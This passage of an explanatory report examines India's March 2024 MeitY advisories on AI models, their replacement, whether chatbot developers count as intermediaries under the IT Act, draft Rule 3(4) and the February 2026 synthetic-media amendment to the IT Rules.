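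Some of this criticism was exaggerated, since nobody had yet refused anyone permission. The more careful complaint was about competition. In *India's Nimble AI Approach*, Nachiappan reports that start-ups warned approvals would favour large companies, which can afford to deal with regulators. In its March 2023 slides, MeitY had listed fair access for start-ups as part of an open internet, so the start-ups were asking the ministry to keep to its stated aim.

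Chandrasekhar responded on Monday 4 March in posts on X, which appear in ThePrint's *Govt clarifies on advisory asking companies to seek nod for AI platforms*. He wrote that the permission step was "only for large platforms and will not apply to startups" and that it concerned untested AI. He described permission, labels and users' consent as an "insurance policy" for platforms, which consumers could otherwise sue.

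Vaishnaw described a different exemption. He told reporters that the advisory applied to social media platforms and not to healthcare or agriculture, and that it was advice to "test your model before launching" rather than a regulatory framework, according to The Wire (2024). Both ministers' exemptions would have covered Desai's pest detector, but they differed in other cases. A large company selling diagnostic software to hospitals was exempt according to Vaishnaw but perhaps not according to Chandrasekhar, while a new social network with a few thousand users was exempt according to Chandrasekhar but perhaps not according to Vaishnaw. Neither exemption was in the advisory. Size is also an odd criterion for a policy about harm, because a small company's model can deceive people as thoroughly as Google's.

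The insurance argument was even weaker. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, asked how the government could provide insurance in a private dispute between two parties. Nothing in the advisory stopped a consumer from suing a company that had permission. A clear warning might well help a company in court, because the user would have known the risk, but the company could post one without government permission. Nine days earlier, Chandrasekhar had also told Google that admitting unreliability was no excuse. He may have meant that a warning helps a company against customers but not against the state. That position is coherent, but it would not reassure a company in a dispute with the state.

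### What changed on 15 March

MeitY replaced the advisory on 15 March, the day before the companies' compliance reports were due. The December advisory stayed in place. The table draws on the ministry's text of 1 March and on comparisons by the law firms S&R Associates (in Chambers' *Investing in AI in India*) and Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan (in *MeitY Advisory*).

| Item | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 |
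|---|---|---|
| Government permission | Needed before offering an "under-testing" or unreliable model to users in India | Not needed |
| Labels on unreliable models | Required | Required |
| Consent pop-ups | Companies "may" use them to warn users | Companies should use them, or something equivalent |
| Bias and elections | Services must not permit bias or discrimination, or threaten the integrity of elections | The same |
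| Unlawful content made or shared with AI | Anything that breaks rule 3(1)(b) or the IT Act | Anything that breaks those or any other law in force |
| Metadata on synthetic media that could mislead | Must make it possible to trace the tool and the first originator | Must identify the tool and, if a user alters the material, that user or computer |
| Status report to MeitY | Within 15 days | None |

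The ministry withdrew the permission requirement and the report, but it now expected pop-ups, which it had previously only suggested, and widened the range of unlawful content. The labelling clause, quoted in Inc42's *IT Ministry Removes Approval Need For New AI Models Rollout*, now also covered "further development" on unreliable models, so a company that adapted someone else's model would have to label its own version.

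Under the IT Rules, only the largest social media platforms have to trace the first originator of a message, and only for serious matters such as national security or child sexual abuse. The 1 March advisory asked every intermediary whose tools could produce a deepfake to make such tracing possible. The second text narrowed this request, asking only that the metadata identify anyone who alters the material, but Tripathy still judged the tagging slow and expensive to carry out.

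Nachiappan, a research fellow at the National University of Singapore, reads the reversal as evidence of an agile government that corrects itself quickly. The correction took only two weeks, but any start-up could have raised the objections that led to it beforehand, and MeitY left "unreliable" and "bias" undefined in the 15 March text too. A later MeitY advisory on the prompt removal of prohibited content cited both the December and the 15 March advisories as still continuing, and again gave an open, safe, trusted and accountable internet as the aim, according to Mondaq's *New MeitY Advisory Seeks Prompt Removal Of Prohibited Content From Platforms*.

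### Releasing a test chatbot

A social network with 20 million users in India might want to try out a chatbot on 10,000 of them. The chatbot answers questions and makes pictures, and the company admits that it is still testing the tool.

If the company is ready on Monday 4 March, it must get permission before it can launch. The letter gives no form, fee, criteria or time limit for this, only the contact details of the ministry's cyber law group. Once it has permission, the company must label the chatbot as fallible, and it may add a pop-up. Its terms of service must tell users what happens to people who post unlawful content, and any picture that could be used as a deepfake must carry a permanent marker traceable to the person who first made it. The company must also report to MeitY by 16 March on what it has done, even if its application is still pending.

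If the company is ready on Monday 18 March, it can launch that morning with a label and a pop-up, and it doesn't have to report to the ministry. Its pictures still need markers. If a tester asks for a picture of the schoolteacher from the earlier example holding an investment certificate, the file must show that the company's tool made the picture. If the tester then alters it, the metadata should identify the tester or the computer. The ministry wants this metadata to be permanent, but a screenshot would not contain any metadata embedded in the original file.

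The obligations of a start-up with three employees and the same product depend largely on whether it counts as an intermediary. If it does, the 1 March text required it to seek permission, but Chandrasekhar exempted it in his post. From 15 March nobody needed permission, but MeitY had not written his exemption into the new text, so on its face the start-up had to add the same labels, pop-ups and markers as the social network.

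Suppose the chatbot gives a tester the answer that Gemini gave about Modi on its first day, after the company has labelled the chatbot unreliable and the tester has clicked through the pop-up. Under either March text, the service must still not "permit any bias", and Chandrasekhar had already said that admitting a service is unreliable exempts nobody from the law. The company could therefore follow all the labelling instructions in the 15 March advisory and still face the same complaint from the minister as Google did in February.

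## Whether existing law could carry the advisories

MeitY under Chandrasekhar argued that the IT Act and the IT Rules already covered the harms AI caused users, so an advisory only spelled out duties that companies already had. Critics replied that the advisories created new duties, and that MeitY had no authority to do this by letter. Each side was right about some of the duties, but it was unclear whether the rules applied to the companies that make AI models.

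### Whether an AI developer is an intermediary

The law firm CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India* notes that the IT Rules are not a general law on AI. One part of them binds publishers of digital news and streaming services, but the due diligence duties that the advisories relied on bind only intermediaries. Section 2(1)(w) of the IT Act defines an intermediary as someone who "on behalf of another person receives, stores or transmits" an electronic record, or "provides any service with respect to that record". The definition, which Amnesty International's *Submission on Draft Amendments to the Information Technology* (2026) reproduces, lists examples including telecom companies, web hosts, search engines, online marketplaces and cyber cafes. These businesses mostly handle material from others.

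A chatbot fits part of this definition. When a user types a question, the company receives a record from that user, and answering it is arguably a service with respect to that record. But Chandrasekhar objected to the answer Gemini gave when a user asked about Modi in February 2024, not to the question. Google's own model had composed that answer, and it is hard to say on whose behalf Google was transmitting it. The best candidate is the user who asked, but then a law firm that emails a client an opinion would also be an intermediary, and the definition can hardly be meant to reach that far.

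The Internet Governance Project noted in 2024 that the IT Rules do not expressly treat AI models as intermediaries or publishers, and thought a company might challenge the March advisory in court on that ground. The law firm JSA wrote in *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) that rule 13 allows guidance and advisories to publishers, but that it was unclear whether the rules let MeitY issue advisories on AI governance.

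A member of the lower house asked the government whether chatbots were intermediaries, and whether separate guidelines would distinguish services that give access to other people's content from those that generate their own. According to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), Jitin Prasada, Chandrasekhar's successor, replied on 29 July 2026 that it depends on "the nature of the service provided, the functions performed" and the applicable law. This is sound but incomplete. A social network is an intermediary for a picture that a user uploads, and it remains one even if it also runs a chatbot. But Prasada did not say whether a chatbot is itself an intermediary, although MeitY had written to companies about their chatbots in March 2024 as though the matter were settled.

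Even if a chatbot company is an intermediary, it may have no safe harbour for what the chatbot writes. Section 79 protects companies that do not initiate a transmission, select who receives it or modify the information, according to Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026). A model that composes an answer does more than modify information. Google's safe harbour for Gemini's answers was therefore doubtful from the start, so the threat of losing it was weaker. Google could still be liable if an answer broke another law, but that would be true without any advisory.

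In autumn 2026 the government began arguing that platforms were too active to count as carriers. In September, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads* (2026), it questioned whether Meta was an intermediary for the advertisements it runs. In November a senior official told Business Standard that a platform whose algorithms rank or promote posts "is no longer just a pipeline", so its blanket protection should be reconsidered. If ranking other people's posts is too active a role for full protection, generating text must be as well. That would make AI companies easier to sue but harder to govern through the IT Rules, which rely on the threat of withdrawing safe harbour.

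A February 2026 amendment to the rules put duties on intermediaries that offer tools for creating synthetic media, according to DSCI's *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026). MeitY evidently assumed that the provider of such a tool can be an intermediary. But rules made under an Act cannot widen the Act's definitions, so a company that sells an image generator and hosts nothing for anyone could still argue that the amendment does not apply to it.

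### What a company risked by ignoring an advisory

Rule 7 removes safe harbour from an intermediary that fails to observe the rules, and it does not mention advisories. The advisories sounded more threatening. JSA notes that the letters of December 2023 and 1 March 2024 both warned intermediaries, platforms and users of severe penal consequences. The warning was about breaches of the IT Act, the IT Rules and criminal law, but a compliance officer could easily have taken it to cover breaches of the letter as well. A platform that left deepfakes up also risked its safe harbour, on the reasoning Chandrasekhar gave Parliament in February 2024.

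In March 2024, according to the law firm JSA, Chandrasekhar and Vaishnaw confirmed that the new advisory was not binding and only encouraged voluntary compliance, to help companies avoid being sued by consumers. JSA added that Indian courts had held many times that advisories are not binding. The ministers' statements are hard to reconcile with the advisory, which told companies they needed the government's "explicit permission", but they are the best evidence of what the government thought it could enforce.

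Suppose that in the first week of March 2024 one platform launches an untested chatbot without asking MeitY, and another receives the schoolteacher's complaint about the fake investment video but leaves the video up without good reason. The first platform has ignored the advisory, but no rule required it to get permission, so rule 7 gives no ground for removing its protection. The second may well lose its protection, but it would have done so without the advisory too.

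The same test applies to the advisories' other provisions. The IT Rules already required platforms to inform users about prohibited content and act against impersonation, but at the time they did not require status reports, labels on unreliable models or pop-ups about the models' mistakes.

MeitY had a better argument than the ones its ministers made, based on the rules' requirement of "reasonable efforts". A court deciding what is reasonable might treat an advisory as evidence of what a careful platform would do, such as marking synthetic video so that others can recognise it. The advisory would then carry some weight without being binding. This argument does not justify the permission requirement, because applying to a ministry is not an effort to keep anything off a service. It also does not justify the stricter December demand that platforms "ensure" users posted nothing prohibited.

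MeitY's earlier AI advisories "lacked statutory force and were not enforced thoroughly", according to a Mondaq article (2026). MeitY dropped the permission requirement after two weeks, which left little time for the court challenge the Internet Governance Project had thought possible.

### Draft Rule 3(4)

On 30 March 2026 MeitY proposed to make its advisories binding. Draft Rule 3(4) would require intermediaries to comply with any advisory, clarification, direction, guideline or similar document that the ministry issued in writing about the "implementation, interpretation or operationalisation" of the due diligence rules. Compliance would become part of due diligence under section 79, so a company that ignored an advisory could lose its safe harbour under rule 7.

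The draft requires each document to name its legal basis, state whom it covers and what they must do, and be consistent with the IT Act and the rules. MeitY's notice defended the package with the familiar commitment to an "open, safe, trusted and accountable Internet", quoted in ThePrint's *Meity moots IT rules tweaks to mandate platforms' compliance with advisories, SOPs* (2026).

The ministry called the changes "clarificatory and procedural in nature", which suggests that companies had been obliged to follow advisories all along. It also said the changes were intended to "strengthen enforceability of ministry directions". ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) explains that no earlier rule had expressly tied compliance with advisories to safe harbour, so platforms could contest an advisory or delay acting on it without a defined legal penalty. Governments sometimes write a rule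 just to remove a doubt, so the draft does not prove on its own that the critics were right about 2024, but it comes close to proving it when combined with the two ministers' statements that the March advisory was not binding.

It is less clear that Rule 3(4) would have given the advisory of 1 March 2024 legal force. The advisory was in writing and invoked the due diligence rules, and MeitY could have argued that requiring prior permission implemented those rules. A company would have answered that nothing in the Act or the rules provides for government approval of AI models, so the advisory added a new requirement. According to JSA's *Evolving safe harbour framework for intermediaries under the proposed amendments* (2026), a direction that overreaches would be open to challenge under article 226 of the Constitution, so a High Court could settle the point.

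Rule 3(4) would make companies bear the risk while the legality of a direction is unresolved. In 2024 a company that thought the permission step unlawful could ignore it and wait for the government to act. With Rule 3(4) in force, it would risk losing its safe harbour while it argued. JSA's lawyers describe the change as one from "reputational pressure" to an express obligation, and advise companies to keep a register of MeitY's directions and assess whether each is consistent with the Act. The rule would still not cover a developer that is not an intermediary.

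The Internet Freedom Foundation argued that the IT Act's rule-making powers do not support such a provision. According to ThePrint, it said that losing safe harbour over any instrument, "however vague, however rapidly issued", would lead intermediaries to over-comply and over-censor. Amnesty International objected that advisories escape the parliamentary scrutiny and public consultation that rules go through, and that the draft does not say whether MeitY must publish them. MeitY had already left one advisory, that of 1 March 2024, unpublished.

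Human Rights Watch (2026) also expected companies to censor legitimate expression rather than risk their safe harbour or their access to the Indian market. It goes too far in describing advisories as replacing court orders and government notifications, because Rule 3(4) adds a duty and leaves those routes unchanged. Its concern about incentives does not depend on that description. The limits in the draft partly address the complaint about vagueness, but not those about secrecy or haste, and no judge would have to review a direction before it took effect.

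Some lawyers wrote about the draft as if it were already law. On 23 April 2026, for example, *Tightening the Safe Harbour* (Sundaram, 2026) described the amendment rules as promulgated, although the public had until 29 April to comment on them. A rule takes legal effect only when the government notifies it by publishing the final text in the official gazette. On 22 August an official said MeitY might notify the provision on advisories separately from the rest of the package, according to *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (Hindustan Times, 2026). News reports up to early December 2026 record no such notification. On that evidence, Rule 3(4) is a draft, and a company still cannot lose safe harbour merely for ignoring an advisory.

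MeitY has continued to issue advisories. One covered in Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) on 2 December calls on platforms to share the government's takedown notices, including the alleged violation, with the users affected. This would help users contest removals, and Rule 3(4) would require platforms to comply. Binding advisories could therefore protect speech as well as restrict it, although MeitY could withdraw that protection by issuing another advisory.

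### Whether India needs a new statute

Chandrasekhar had himself promoted a new statute. MeitY announced in 2022 that it would replace the IT Act of 2000, and in March 2023 he presented slides outlining its successor, the Digital India Act. The Internet Governance Project expected the new act to cover algorithmic accountability and human oversight of algorithmic decisions, though it thought the slides treated harm from AI mainly as misinformation. In March 2024, three months before he left office, the ministry had still not disclosed a draft. The IT Act has not been replaced since, and in November 2026 officials were still discussing amendments to it.

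The plan for a new law does not contradict what Chandrasekhar told Parliament, because a minister can believe that the existing law deals adequately with deepfakes and still want a better one. But the plan does weaken the broader claim that existing law covered AI harms, since the IT Rules do not require human oversight of decisions such as a bank's refusal of a loan.

After Chandrasekhar left office, the government continued to rely on existing law. It issued AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* (2026). Guidelines do not create offences or penalties, so enforcement still depended on other laws. According to the law firm Khaitan & Co (2026), the government's position was that the IT Act, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 and criminal law were enough.

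#### The February 2026 amendment

MeitY then amended the IT Rules to cover AI. The amendment, on "synthetically generated information", was notified on 10 February 2026 and took effect ten days later. LiveLaw (2026) explains that the term covers audio and visual content created or altered by computer so that it appears real. The amendment exempts routine editing, accessibility improvements and teaching materials. Intermediaries must label permissible synthetic content, attach traceable metadata to it, and use reasonable technical measures to stop users making or spreading unlawful synthetic content.

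In March 2024 MeitY asked for labels and metadata by letter. After publishing a draft for consultation in October 2025, it made them a legal requirement, using its rule-making power under section 87 of the IT Act. This answers most of the objection that the advisories lacked authority, at least for companies that are clearly intermediaries. It also shows that MeitY could have put much of the March 2024 advisory into rules without going to Parliament. The amendment's reported duties do not include getting permission to launch a model.

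The amendment also shortened the deadlines. A platform now has three hours, instead of 36, to remove unlawful content after a valid court order or government direction. For complaints about nudity, sexual imagery or impersonation, the limit fell from 24 hours to two, according to Outlook India's *Centre Cuts Sensitive Content Takedown Window To 2 Hours* (2026). If the schoolteacher complained at ten on a Monday morning, the platform would now have until noon, instead of ten on Tuesday, which leaves very little time to consider whether the video might be parody.

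These deadlines were already in force in August 2026, when several news reports, including The New Indian Express' *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (2026), called them proposals. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), published in the gazette on 26 February, corrects errors in the notification of 10 February, G.S.R. 120(E). The confusion may have come from a parliamentary committee's report published the same week as those news reports. According to The Week (2026), it quoted MeitY as saying it had prepared "draft amendments" on deepfakes.

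According to LiveLaw, the new definition covers only sound and images. Gemini's written answer about Modi would fall outside it, so the amendment does not settle the dispute that came just before the March 2024 advisory.

#### The turn towards legislation

On 30 March 2026, the day MeitY published draft Rule 3(4), the parliamentary committee that oversees the ministry, chaired by Nishikant Dubey of the governing party, presented *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues*. According to Khaitan & Co, the committee recommended that the government explore a comprehensive law to prevent the misuse of AI, which the firm calls a notable departure from the official view. The recommendation is only to explore such a law, but Parliament would have to pass it, whereas Rule 3(4) would let the ministry add to companies' duties by letter.

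Vaishnaw moved in the committee's direction over the next few months. On 20 February, the day the amendment took effect, he had said that the world increasingly saw India's "techno-legal" approach to AI and deepfakes as a benchmark (Asianet Newsable, 2026). By 10 June he was saying that measures under the IT Act might not be adequate for AI (CIO Insider, 2026). He told the Press Trust of India that "the world of AI is very different" from the world of 2000, when Parliament passed the Act. IAPP (2026), which quotes the interview, said this seemed to contradict the government's earlier position.

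Not all of his colleagues sounded as committed. On 29 July, nearly three weeks after MeitY's secretary said drafting would begin, Prasada told Parliament only that any measures, "if considered necessary", would go through the usual legislative procedures. He also described the IT Act as technology-neutral, which is close to Chandrasekhar's position in 2023.

A new statute is not obviously necessary for deepfakes on social networks, because the IT Rules now cover them explicitly and set a deadline for action. The case for a statute is much stronger where a company makes a model but doesn't host other people's posts, or where the government wants to control a model's release before anyone is harmed. The threat of losing safe harbour works poorly in both situations. Parliament could give the government direct power over AI developers, and specify what tests a model must pass and who may refuse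 permission to release it.

The changes officials were discussing in November were narrower. Withdrawing blanket safe harbour from platforms that rank content would require an amendment to the IT Act, and Business Standard reported that the talks were at a preliminary stage. Free Press Journal's *Clash With Big Tech* reports that officials were also considering making companies give advance notice of major product changes. This resembles the permission step of March 2024, although a company that has to give notice might not have to wait for an answer.

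Officials also wanted to let people ask platforms directly to remove deepfakes and intimate images of themselves. The IT Rules have let victims complain to platforms since 2021, and since February 2026 platforms have had two hours to act. Yet one official told Business Standard that removing most such content currently takes a police complaint or a court order. Either the official had overlooked the rule or victims were finding it of little use. In the second case, repeating the rule in a statute would not by itself make platforms respond.
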